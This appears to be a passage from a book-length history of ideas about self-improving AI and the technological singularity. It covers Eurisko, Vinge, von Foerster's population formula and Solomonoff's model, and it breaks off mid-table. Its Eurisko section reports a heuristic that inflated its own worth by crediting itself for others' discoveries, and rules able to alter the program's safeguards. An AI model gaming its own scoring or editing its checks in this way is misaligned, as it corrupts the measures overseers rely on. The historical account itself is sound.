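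People had to tell the General Problem Solver (GPS) which differences between its current state and its goal mattered, and which actions reduced them. In 1960, Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed that GPS could treat the choice of differences as another problem and so improve its own method. They worked through the idea on paper, but GPS did not become a program that improved itself. Finding a better way to solve puzzles was a much less well-defined problem than the puzzles GPS could solve. By 1969, when George Ernst and Newell published a book on it, GPS could handle eleven kinds of problem from several fields, but people still had to specify the important differences for each kind.

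Douglas Lenat had more success with AM, a program he described in his 1976 Stanford doctoral thesis. AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding something interesting. One heuristic suggested looking at extreme cases, and AM arrived at the primes by examining numbers with very few divisors. It also arrived at addition and multiplication, and conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. AM proved none of its conjectures, and mathematicians had long known all its important results.

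After its early discoveries, AM produced less and less of interest. Lenat concluded that its heuristics suited sets and simple arithmetic, and that the new concepts needed new heuristics, which AM could not create. He designed Eurisko to create them.

Eurisko stored each heuristic as a record with many entries, such as when to apply it, what to do, and how much it had been worth. Mathematical concepts had the same kind of record, so a heuristic could operate on other heuristics as well as on concepts. If a heuristic had usually wasted time but had occasionally led to something valuable, another heuristic could propose a narrower version by changing one entry. Eurisko would try the new version, record the results, and raise or lower its worth. This was self-modification, because the search produced some of the heuristics that guided it.

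Eurisko's best-known success was in a 1981 tournament for the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Players designed a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits, under long and complicated rules. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, altered the designs, and looked for general lessons. It settled on many slow, heavily armoured ships, which human players had not thought worth building, and Lenat won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a new fleet.

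Lenat went through the results of Eurisko's runs, discarded bad ideas, and steered the program towards good ones. He credited about 60 per cent of the win to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko. The contest also suited the program because the rules were explicit, simulating a battle took little computing, and each battle had a clear winner, so Eurisko could identify a better fleet when it found one.

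Eurisko was much worse at recognising better heuristics. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown reported that one new rule quickly rose to almost the highest possible worth because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. The rules could alter almost any part of the program, including any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat finally had to put a small part of the code where they could not change it. Another rule was to remove all machine-made heuristics as bad, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted.

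Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna had argued that AM's code did not fully match Lenat's description of it, which made it hard to credit AM's discoveries to the general method. Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) with an explanation that also made the achievement look narrower. AM wrote its concepts as short programs in Lisp, the usual programming language of AI research, and many mathematical ideas take only a few lines of Lisp. A small random change to such a program therefore has a good chance of producing another meaningful idea.

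They gave the example of a short program that tests whether two lists are equal by comparing the first items, then the next, and so on to the end. If a change removes only the comparison of items, the program tests just whether the lists are the same length. That is close to the concept of number, and AM reached it by a small edit. Much of AM's success came from the match between Lisp and elementary mathematics, which Lisp's designers and users had provided.

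Heuristics did not have this advantage. A heuristic written directly in Lisp was long, and a random change usually turned it into nonsense. Lenat invented the new format, with its many short entries, so that small changes were again likely to mean something. Eurisko's self-modification was therefore productive because of an improvement that a human had made. To keep improving itself for long, the program would have had to invent better formats as its subject matter changed, and Lenat and Brown did not show that it could.

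Eurisko is relevant to Good's argument because it showed that a program can modify the rules by which it searches and get useful results. It did not show that each round of changes made the next more productive. Lenat did not release the code, so other researchers could not repeat the runs and separate his contribution from the program's. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand, because he had concluded that programs needed to know a great deal before they could learn much on their own.

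## What did Vernor Vinge claim in the 1980s?

Vinge's main claim in the 1980s was that people would soon create minds greater than their own, and that nobody could foresee the world those minds would make. Good had asked how intelligent machines might design better ones. Vinge came to the subject as a fiction writer who had failed to sell a story about a character far more intelligent than its author.

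### From "Bookworm, Run!" to "True Names"

The first story Vinge attempted was about a human with computer-enhanced intelligence. According to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), his younger sister persuaded him to put it aside and write about a chimpanzee instead. The magazine *Analog* published that story, "Bookworm, Run!", in March 1966. Its hero is the first subject of an experiment in intelligence amplification, and he reaches human intelligence through a direct link between his brain and a computer. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that the ending touches on how radically such a technique might change things, though he did not yet call the change a singularity.

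A human author can still write about a chimpanzee with human intelligence. When Vinge later tried to sell the story of the superintelligent human, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, sent it back with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In the blog essay's interpretation, Campbell meant that people lack the intellectual tools to understand a superhuman mind. If so, they could not understand a society of such minds either.

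This is a little too strong as advice about fiction. An author can spend a month on a decision that a character makes in a second, or think of a solution first and then invent the problem. These tricks make a character look quicker or better informed than any real person, but an author cannot use them to come up with an idea that no human could have had, which was the part of the story Campbell thought impossible.

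Vinge returned to characters of this kind in the novel *Grimm's World* (1969) and the novella "True Names" (1981). He told Kelly in *Singular Visionary*, a mid-1990s *Wired* interview, that he got the idea for "True Names" in 1978 or 1979, when a stranger began typing messages to him over his university's computer. Each tried to work out who the other was, until Vinge excused himself by claiming to be a program called a "personality simulator". In the novella, people with invented online identities fight a malign artificial intelligence for control of a worldwide computer network.

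A friend who read "True Names" when it was new told Vinge it was "too far out". She read it again four years later and found it "really too conventional", according to Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999). Ordinary technical progress had overtaken the story. An author can guard against that by being bolder, but boldness does not help with a superhuman character.

### The panel of 1982

In 1982 Vinge spoke on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, at Carnegie Mellon University. He remembered that Minsky and the science-fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan also took part. In an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling the audience that human-level artificial intelligence would shake the world, and that what happened after superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He thought the word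 "singularity" had probably occurred to him while he was speaking.

Vinge gave another account of the panel to the magazine *Locus* in 2001, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes. He said that things would be "in some sense unknowable" because "the creative impetus would not be from us". This reason concerns who does the inventing, so it would hold even if the new minds invented things no faster than people do.

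All these accounts come from Vinge himself, about two decades or more after the event. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but his memory was not exact. He told *Locus* that the *Omni* piece ran to 900 words, while *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (Vinge 1993) lists it at 711. The earliest firm evidence is therefore the January 1983 issue of *Omni*. Vinge calls that column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* on his website.

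### The argument in *Omni*

The column's best-known passage leads from the prediction that the world will "pass far beyond our understanding" to Vinge's complaint about needing a nuclear war in his stories. With the connecting steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. People will soon create intelligences greater than their own.
2. Those intelligences will then shape events.
3. People cannot foresee what a greater intelligence will do.
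4. So people cannot foresee the world after such intelligences arrive.
5. Unless something stops progress, they will arrive within a century.
6. So a realistic story set further ahead than that needs a disaster, such as a nuclear war, to hold progress back.

Vinge's argument would still hold if people built only one generation of greater minds, and those minds never improved themselves or designed other machines. Vinge told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's paper, which he thought presented the same ideas very clearly. The remark suggests that he had already worked out his own version, but he did not say when he found the paper.

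The passage contains no argument that the new intelligences will arrive within a century. It also leaves open whether they would be in charge. People might use a greater mind as an adviser and keep making the decisions themselves, in which case much of the future would still depend on familiar human motives. Good's 1970 scenario, in which a machine gains power by giving good advice, is one reason to doubt that this arrangement would last.

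The war has to be very destructive. The Second World War sped up work on radar, computers and nuclear energy, and a future war that left laboratories standing could bring superhuman intelligence closer. Vinge described the plot device to Blaschke as "an incredibly big disaster that sends us to a lower technological level", and called it one of several obvious ways round the problem. An author can also suppose that superhuman intelligence is impossible, much as Good had considered a "ceiling" on machine intelligence in 1962. Vinge did this in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where such intelligence is possible only in some parts of the galaxy.

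### What the black hole was meant to explain

Vinge was making a claim about the limits of knowledge when he called the coming change as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole. Kelly later described a singularity to him in mathematical terms, as the point at which a function "goes infinite", and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge did not address infinity in his answer, but said he used the word because things are "completely unknowable" beyond that point.

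He was more precise in the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. By analogy with mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". A simple example is the function |*x*|, which turns negative numbers into positive ones and has a V-shaped graph. The function is finite at the bottom of the V, where it equals zero, but its slope jumps there from −1 to 1. Anyone who had measured only the left-hand side would wrongly expect the line to keep falling past that point.

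Vinge didn't need to borrow the mathematical term from popular science, because his 1971 doctorate was partly in geometric function theory, a branch of mathematics in which singularities are common. His explanations from the 1990s and 2005 cannot prove what he was thinking in 1983, but they are consistent with what he wrote then.

In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge gave a slightly different reason for choosing the black hole, which was that only a few types of information can come out of one. In general relativity these are its mass, electric charge and spin, which are enough for an astronomer to predict how a nearby star will orbit. If the comparison holds in this respect, people might still know a few large facts about what lies beyond a technological singularity but none of the detail, which is a weaker claim than "impenetrable" and easier to defend.

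### The empty Earth of *Marooned in Realtime*

Vinge found another way round his problem in the novel *Marooned in Realtime*, which *Analog* serialised from May to August 1986. The plot depends on "bobbles", sealed bubbles inside which no time passes. A small group of people who were inside bobbles in the twenty-third century or earlier eventually come together on an Earth fifty million years older, where everyone else has gone. One of the group's leaders is murdered, and the characters have to work out who killed her and what happened to humanity.

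The survivors have rival theories about the disappearance, including ecological collapse, nuclear war and an alien attack. In a speech quoted in *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens, 2015), a master's thesis on the idea in fiction, one character argues that it is absurd to call the event by its usual name, "the Extinction". The character says "It was a Singularity", in which people became more intelligent and moved on to something the survivors cannot understand.

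Vinge never confirms this in the book, though he seems to favour it. The bobbles let him set a story after the Singularity without showing any superhuman characters, because his characters were inside them when it happened and know about as much of it as the reader does.

The theory is also hard for characters or readers to test. If greater minds might do anything, the theory fits ruined cities, intact cities or no cities at all. The characters do have one piece of evidence that favours it. According to Brand's (1999) summary of the novel in *The Singularity*, the records left behind show that innovations which used to take years were taking months and then days, and then the records stop. A war or a plague could have struck at just that moment, but the timing would be a coincidence.

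### How much depended on growth curves?

In *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge made growth curves an explicit part of the argument. The character who defends the Singularity begins by saying that almost every measure of progress grew exponentially over the last two thousand years of civilisation. From the nineteenth century on, people extended these trends and made predictions that seemed absurd but came true, such as vehicles faster than sound by the middle of the twentieth century and men on the moon soon afterwards. In the novel, people could raise human intelligence itself by 2200, and "intelligence is the basis of all progress". The character guesses that by the middle of that century people could have achieved any goal that anyone could state objectively and without contradiction, and that fifty years later there would still be goals, "but not what we could understand".

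The curves support only the first part of this speech, the claim that technology will keep advancing until it can raise intelligence. They do not explain why forecasting should then fail, because a forecaster can extend an exponential curve indefinitely. Forecasting fails because of the new minds. The speaker defines a Singularity as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and adds that these models are beyond human intelligence.

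Ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time, can produce the acceleration in the records from years to months to days. Suppose inventors make one major innovation a year at first, and the number per year doubles every decade. After about eight and a half doublings, or 85 years, they make one every day.

The guess that people could achieve any goal goes far beyond what the curves support. Building a perpetual-motion machine, for example, is an objective goal that involves no logical contradiction, but it would break the laws of thermodynamics. Greater intelligence might reveal that some supposed laws are mistaken, but faster progress alone is no reason to think that all of them are.

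Vinge wrote an afterword in his own voice, which is better evidence of his opinions than a character's speech. Brand dates it to 1985. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) quotes its prediction that, without a general war, readers would come to understand the Singularity "by living through it", so Vinge applied the condition about war to real life as well as to fiction. Broderick also quotes him apologising for the slow progress in the story, where a plague war around the year 2000 sets technology back and the Singularity comes shortly after 2210. Vinge suspected that this was "a snail's pace", but he had needed civilisation to last long enough for a plot, so the date in the novel is not his forecast.

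In the 1980s, Vinge used growth curves to make the arrival of greater minds believable, but he based his claim about what would follow on the nature of those minds. The sentences Broderick quotes from the afterword contain no curve or calculation to support the expected date. By 1993 Vinge was deriving a range of years from the steady improvement of computer hardware, but it would be a mistake to assume that he had already done so in *Omni*.

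Readers could easily take a simpler idea from the novel. Jo Walton, a novelist who read it in 1987, later recalled in an essay for Reactor that the idea was that "technological progress would spiral so fast that something incomprehensible would happen". Her summary includes the acceleration and the incomprehensible outcome but omits the greater intelligence that was supposed to connect them.

### Can anyone predict a greater mind?

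In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, summarised a school of thought that he associated with Vinge. The essay, reproduced in part in Fabius Maximus' *Has America grown old, and can no longer grow?* (2012), states the unpredictability claim in its strongest form, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level. On this view, the future after the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence is therefore "absolutely unpredictable". The wording is Yudkowsky's, not Vinge's.

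The point about moves is sound, because a weak player who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could make that move himself on his own turns and play as well as Deep Blue. He may guess some moves, such as when only one is legal, but not all of them.

It does not follow that he can predict nothing, because he can predict that he will lose. Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, and for a player rated *D* points above an opponent the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

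1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, a lead of 400 to 0.91, and a lead of 800 to 0.99. As the gap widens, the weaker player finds it harder to foresee the stronger player's moves but easier to foresee the result.

This kind of forecast works only because everyone knows that a chess player is trying to win. A father who is letting his daughter win will lose however skilled he is, and someone who did not know his aim would confidently predict the wrong result. Vinge's strongest argument for unpredictability is therefore that people might not know what greater minds want. In *Marooned in Realtime*, slightly superhuman people of the early twenty-third century find a way to extract antimatter directly from the sun. Two years later, a slightly more intelligent group finds the project boring.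 An observer who knew only how capable these people were would have predicted that they would build bigger antimatter plants.

Even so, people could predict some things. Whoever builds a mind may have some influence over its aims, although Good and Minsky both doubted that this would be easy. Some steps, such as securing a supply of energy, are useful for almost any aim. People can also rule out outcomes that would break the laws of physics, provided they have the laws right. The speaker in Vinge's novel makes general forecasts of this kind too, since he expects the greater minds to have goals and to strive for them.

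Vinge sometimes claimed that people would be unable to understand a world of superhuman minds even with patient help, which the chess example does not address. In the Lightspeed interview he imagined bringing Mark Twain into the twenty-first century. Twain could not have predicted it, but someone could explain it to him in a day or two, whereas nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that, compared with superhuman minds, people would be like the goldfish. But a goldfish has no language and cannot follow any explanation, while people have learned to reason about things they cannot picture, such as spaces with a thousand dimensions. The comparison assumes that superhuman minds would have thoughts that no explanation could convey to people, which is an open question.

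A friend of Vinge's who worked in robotics raised a different objection, that the future would not be unintelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he intended to do. Vinge accepted this for people who amplified their own intelligence. They might understand each stage as they reached it, but that would not help anyone describe the later stages in advance.

The strength of Vinge's claim varied. He told Kelly that things beyond the singularity were "completely unknowable", but in his 2005 slides he wrote only that they were "less knowable/predictable than before". The chess example counts against the first version and is compatible with the second. The weaker version is also enough to support his complaint in *Omni*, because a novelist has to describe events step by step, even if knowing the outcome might satisfy a forecaster.

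## How can a growth curve reach infinity in a finite time?

Von Foerster's formula for world population and Solomonoff's for artificial intelligence each describe a quantity that becomes infinite at a definite date, which Vinge's claim about foresight does not. In both formulas the quantity helps to produce its own growth, but that alone isn't enough to make it infinite. Money in a savings account does too, and compound interest still gives a finite balance at every date. The outcome depends on whether the percentage growth rate stays the same or rises as the quantity gets larger.

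### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let *x* be the quantity, *x*₀ its starting value, and d*x*/d*t* the speed at which it grows. In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to the quantity:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*

Here *k* is a constant growth rate, such as 0.02 for 2 per cent a year. The solution is *x* = *x*₀*e*^(*kt*), where *e* is about 2.718. *x* can become enormous, but it is finite for every value of *t*. The doubling time is about 0.69/*k*, or 35 years at 2 per cent, however large *x* is.

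In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, the speed is proportional to the square of the quantity:

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²

The easiest way to solve this is to follow 1/*x* instead of *x*. The rate of change of 1/*x* is −(d*x*/d*t*)/*x*², which equals −*k*. So 1/*x* falls in a straight line from 1/*x*₀ and reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*kx*₀), when *x* becomes infinite. The solution is *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*).

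Suppose two quantities start at 100 and initially grow by 2 per cent a year, one exponentially and the other hyperbolically. The exponential one has a *k* of 0.02, while the hyperbolic one has a *k* of 0.0002, because 0.0002 × 100² = 2. The hyperbolic formula reaches infinity after 1/(0.0002 × 100) = 50 years.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 125 |
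| 25 | 165 | 200 |
| 40 | 223 | 500 |
| 45 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 49 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 272 | infinite |

After ten years the two curves differ by only about 2 per cent, so someone with slightly inaccurate measurements could not tell which one the quantity was following. The curves separate because the hyperbolic quantity's growth rate rises with its size. It grows at 2 per cent a year at 100, 4 per cent at 200, and 20 per cent at 1,000.

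If d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^*p*, *x* reaches infinity in a finite time for any power *p* above 1, not only for *p* = 2. With a starting growth rate *g*, the time taken is 1/((*p* − 1)*g*). At 2 per cent a year, this gives 50 years for *p* = 2, 100 years for *p* = 1.5 and 500 years for *p* = 1.1. At *p* = 1, growth is exponential and *x* never reaches infinity. A forecaster who extends such a curve therefore needs a very accurate estimate of *p*, since a modest error can move the date by centuries.

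### Ever shorter doublings

Doubling times give the same result without calculus. In the hyperbolic example, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so on. Each doubling takes half the time left before year 50, so infinitely many fit before then. Whenever each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time for all of them is twice the length of the first.

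Yudkowsky later applied this to computers in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and the researchers who improve them are artificial intelligences running on those computers. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that. On this reasoning, computer speed would become infinite four years after the process began.

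The tenth doubling would take a day and a half and the twentieth two minutes, and in that time people or machines would have to design, manufacture and install new chips. Faster thinking shortens only the design work. If manufacturing always took a month, there could never be more than one doubling a month. Growth would settle into a very fast exponential, which is finite at every date.

It is also not enough for each doubling to be quicker than the one before. Suppose the first takes two years, the second one year, the third two-thirds of a year, the fourth half a year, and the *n*th 2/*n* years. A hundred doublings then take a little over ten years and a thousand take about fifteen, but the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue, so the quantity never becomes infinite. Evidence that technology is doubling faster and faster is therefore not enough to show that it is heading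 for a finite-time singularity.

### The population formula of 1960

The best-known attempt to fit a hyperbola to real data is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. Von Foerster wrote it with two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. The historian MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster was by then a leader in cybernetics.

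Biologists usually assumed that a population's growth rate falls as its numbers rise, because its members compete for food and space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply at first, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. In game theory terms, humanity could act as a single player against nature. More people might then make a stronger coalition, with better technology and lower death rates, so the growth rate would rise with the population.

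They did not assume how strong this effect was. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, threw out any that seemed to be copied from one another, and looked for the curve that fitted best. With *N* for the number of people and *t* for the year, it was

*N* = 179,000,000,000/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. An exponent of 0.99 in this formula means that population had grown at a rate proportional to *N* to the power 2.01, almost exactly the square of its size. The physicist Richard Fowler also favoured a square law and worked out its mathematics in *Binary Population Growth Processes* (1983).

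The good fit supports the curve but is only weak evidence for the coalition theory, because any other cause that made growth rates rise in the same way would fit equally well. The fit also relies on rough population figures, since there was no world census in the first century.

The date came with a margin of five and a half years either way. That margin measures only how far the data points scatter around the curve, and leaves out the main risk in the forecast, which was that population would stop following the formula. The choice of day was partly a joke. The .87 in the formula corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

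The paper checked its formula against past data and found that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extending the curve backwards put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The paper took this as a sign that the coalition assumption fails in the distant past.

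The formula must also fail in the future, even with unlimited food. Its yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the population becomes infinite. Two years before that date, the formula gives a population of about 90 billion, growing at about 50 per cent a year. To grow that fast, every female on Earth, including infants and great-grandmothers, would have to bear a child every year while nobody died. Human biology would therefore make the formula fail well before it reached infinity.

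It is hard to tell how seriously von Foerster meant all this. The authors wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not die of hunger but would be "squeezed to death". MacEachern found in von Foerster's archive that they had first planned to have humanity "choke". He also notes that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never broke character. When *Science* sent him a reader's joke letter, von Foerster took it seriously and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise at the last minute.

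A witness from the chemical industry cited the forecast in earnest to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 as a reason for using pesticides, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The forecasters themselves proposed cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

### How the population left the curve

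The table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates, in billions, at the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The formula's population figure was about 7 per cent too low for 1960 and more than three and a half times too high for 2020. Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the latest date within the paper's margin of error, the formula gives 15 billion people for 2020, which is still too high.

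For about three decades, though, the real population stayed ahead of the curve. Stuart Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two rechecks published in *Science* during that time: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (July 1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (September 1987). Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) describes the formula as on track through 1973. These accounts fit the table, which puts the real population about 12 per cent above the curve in 1974 and 6 per cent above it in 1987.

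Demographers called the paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to *Science*, but for a while their own projections were less accurate than the paper's. The economist Javier Birchenall revisited the paper in *Science* in October 2026, and Nautilus quotes him as writing that conventional projections "repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s".

According to SciTechDaily, the population began to fall behind the forecast in about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, wrote that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to doomsday. On current estimates the population was within about 1 per cent of the curve in both years, so the date depends on whose figures one uses.

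The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that population growth reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, though nobody knew it at the time. The peak was a little over 2 per cent a year, while the formula required only about 1.5 per cent, so the population pulled ahead of the forecast. The real rate then drifted down while the formula's rate kept rising, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. After that the population's lead shrank, but it took nearly twenty years to disappear. Anyone who checked only the total population in 1987 would have thought the forecast was holding up, although growth had been below the required rate for more than a decade.

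The demographer Dean Spears, in the same article, blames a misunderstanding of where the growth came from. The population grew because sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease helped more children survive, not because people were having many more of them. But death rates can fall only so far, and once parents expect their children to live, they tend to have fewer. A larger and more inventive population did help to keep people alive, much as von Foerster had supposed, but the improvement in survival also removed the conditions for growth to keep accelerating.

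Birchenall similarly thinks the authors took the conditions of their own period for permanent ones. A curve can fit two thousand years of data even if the trend is about to end. He imagines an observer in 200 BCE making the same mistake by extending the trends since the Neolithic. That observer would have expected the world to reach its present population by about the year 1000.

According to SciTechDaily, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the world has done roughly what von Foerster recommended. There is little reason to credit his paper, since Spears thinks birth rates would have fallen even without the coercive policies that fear of overpopulation inspired.

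On 13 November 2026, the world's population was about 8.33 billion, based on the United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) of 8.30 billion on 1 July and growth of 0.83 per cent a year. The American Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower projection of 8.2 billion for July. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference" to mark the day.

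### Solomonoff's milestones

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) applied the same kind of mathematics to machines that do research. He listed seven milestones, the first of which had already happened.

| Milestone | What it is | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The start of modern AI research at the Dartmouth summer study group | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including learning and creative work | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
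| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | The same as C |
| E | A machine with nearly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was built for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
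| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years after the starting point of his equations |

Solomonoff thought B was the bottleneck because too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) was drawing good graduate students away from it. On C, he pointed out that the General Problem Solver had never improved its own methods, and that Lenat had not got Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself.

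Copying the first human-level machine leads from E to F. Training that machine would be expensive, but its memory could be transferred quickly to the next one. Solomonoff estimated that computer science depended on several thousand creative scientists and engineers at most, so ten thousand copies of the machine would match them. He expected falling hardware costs and help from the new machines to make that many affordable within about ten years.

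### The two equations

Solomonoff's model begins when machines have become good enough to do computer science but nobody has yet bought any for the purpose. It has four symbols besides time:

- *c* is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It starts at 1, which stands for the human community alone.
- *x* is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, compared with the starting amount, so it also begins at 1.
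- *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers. At *R* = 1 and starting prices, a year's spending buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- *A* is a constant that sets how fast a community of a given size makes computing cheaper.

The first equation is d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*. The community grows faster when people spend more money or when each dollar buys more computing.

The second is d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. The left-hand side is the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper, and it is proportional to the number of researchers. In 1985 Solomonoff estimated that the cost of computing halved about every four years. *A* must be (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, for the human community alone to produce that rate. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the cost halves every two years.

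The two equations combine into one. The second can be written as d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*, and by the first, *x* = (d*c*/d*t*)/*R*. Substituting this gives

d*x*/d*t* = (*A*/*R*) *c* (d*c*/d*t*)

Since *c* times d*c*/d*t* is the rate of change of *c*²/2, both sides can be added up over time from the starting values *c* = 1 and *x* = 1:

*x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/(2*R*)

Multiplying by *R* turns the left-hand side back into d*c*/d*t*:

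d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

This contains a *c*², as in simple hyperbolic growth. As long as *R* is above zero, *c* starts to rise, the *c*² term eventually outweighs everything else, and *c* reaches infinity at a finite time *T*. Adding up the time that each small increase in *c* takes, from 1 to infinity, gives the following values:

| Spending rate *R* | *T* by exact integration | *T* as Solomonoff printed it |
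|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 years | 4.62 years |
| 0.1 | 11.00 years | 11.11 years |
| 0.01 | 21.38 years | 21.51 years |

His figures are all about a tenth of a year too late. He did not explain his method, but they look like the output of a computer program that advanced the equation in small steps, which tends to lag behind a curve that bends upwards. The error does not affect his argument.

Spending has surprisingly little effect on when the curve reaches infinity. Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays it from about four and a half years to about twenty-one. The delay is no longer than this because, even without help from machines, the human community halves the cost of computing every four years, so after twenty years a dollar buys 32 times as much.

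To choose a realistic *R*, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars. If their price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to 100 million dollars, which he took as the starting point of the equations. Spending ten million dollars a year would then buy a tenth of a community a year at the starting price, so *R* is 0.1 and the infinity comes about eleven years later.

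On that path, machines equal the human community in size after 5.3 years. The whole community is ten times its original size after 9.8 years, a hundred times after 10.9, and infinite about six weeks later. Without the feedback, if machines were added at the same spending rate but did nothing to make computing cheaper, the community would be only 4.3 times its original size after eleven years.

### What Solomonoff thought of the infinity

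He did not believe that anything would become infinite. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean the equations stop being valid near the infinity. Milestone G required only growth by a factor of 100, which he thought "very likely" within the eleven years. He asked readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, lasers, fission power and computers all arriving in a single year.

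But by the time the community has grown a hundredfold, the curve is very close to the point where it reaches infinity. The community takes about a year to grow from ten times its original size to a hundred times, and in that year the price of computing has to fall by a factor of 100. By the end of the year it must be halving every two weeks. Nobody can build a new chip factory in two weeks, and the equations have no term for factories, experiments or anything else that takes a fixed time. The equations may be a reasonable guide to the first five or six years, when costs need to halve every two to four years, but they are least reliable in the last year or two, when most of the growth occurs.

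Solomonoff saw the continuing fall in costs as the critical assumption. The fall had lasted because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, moving from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. Several more were in sight, but for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

He added two corrections after finishing the paper. His estimate of the cost of human-level hardware might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10, which would delay the starting point by six to thirteen years with costs halving every four years. He also thought he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community, by at least as large a factor. Human scientists exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while the parts of a single large machine could share everything in detail. A machine with *n* times the computing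 power might therefore do much more than *n* times the science. He expected the two corrections to partly cancel out.

Neither correction concerns the programs. The model starts from a machine that can already do computer science, and cheap hardware doesn't help if nobody has reached Milestone B. Solomonoff's own range for B was so wide that the eleven years in the equations look misleadingly precise.

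### What if research gets harder?

In Solomonoff's second equation, a community of a given size always halves the cost of computing in the same time, however many halvings it has already achieved. Suppose instead that engineers find the easiest improvements first, and each halving takes more research than the last. A simple way to include this is to multiply the right-hand side by *x*^(−*b*):

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Acx*^(−*b*)

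With *b* = 0 this is the original equation. With *b* = 1, each halving takes twice as much research as the one before. The same steps show that, when *c* is large, d*c*/d*t* grows in proportion to *c* raised to the power 2/(1 + *b*). By the earlier rule, there is a finite-time singularity only if this power is above 1, so only if *b* is below 1.

| Research needed for each halving, compared with the last | Power of *c* | Infinity at *R* = 0.1 |
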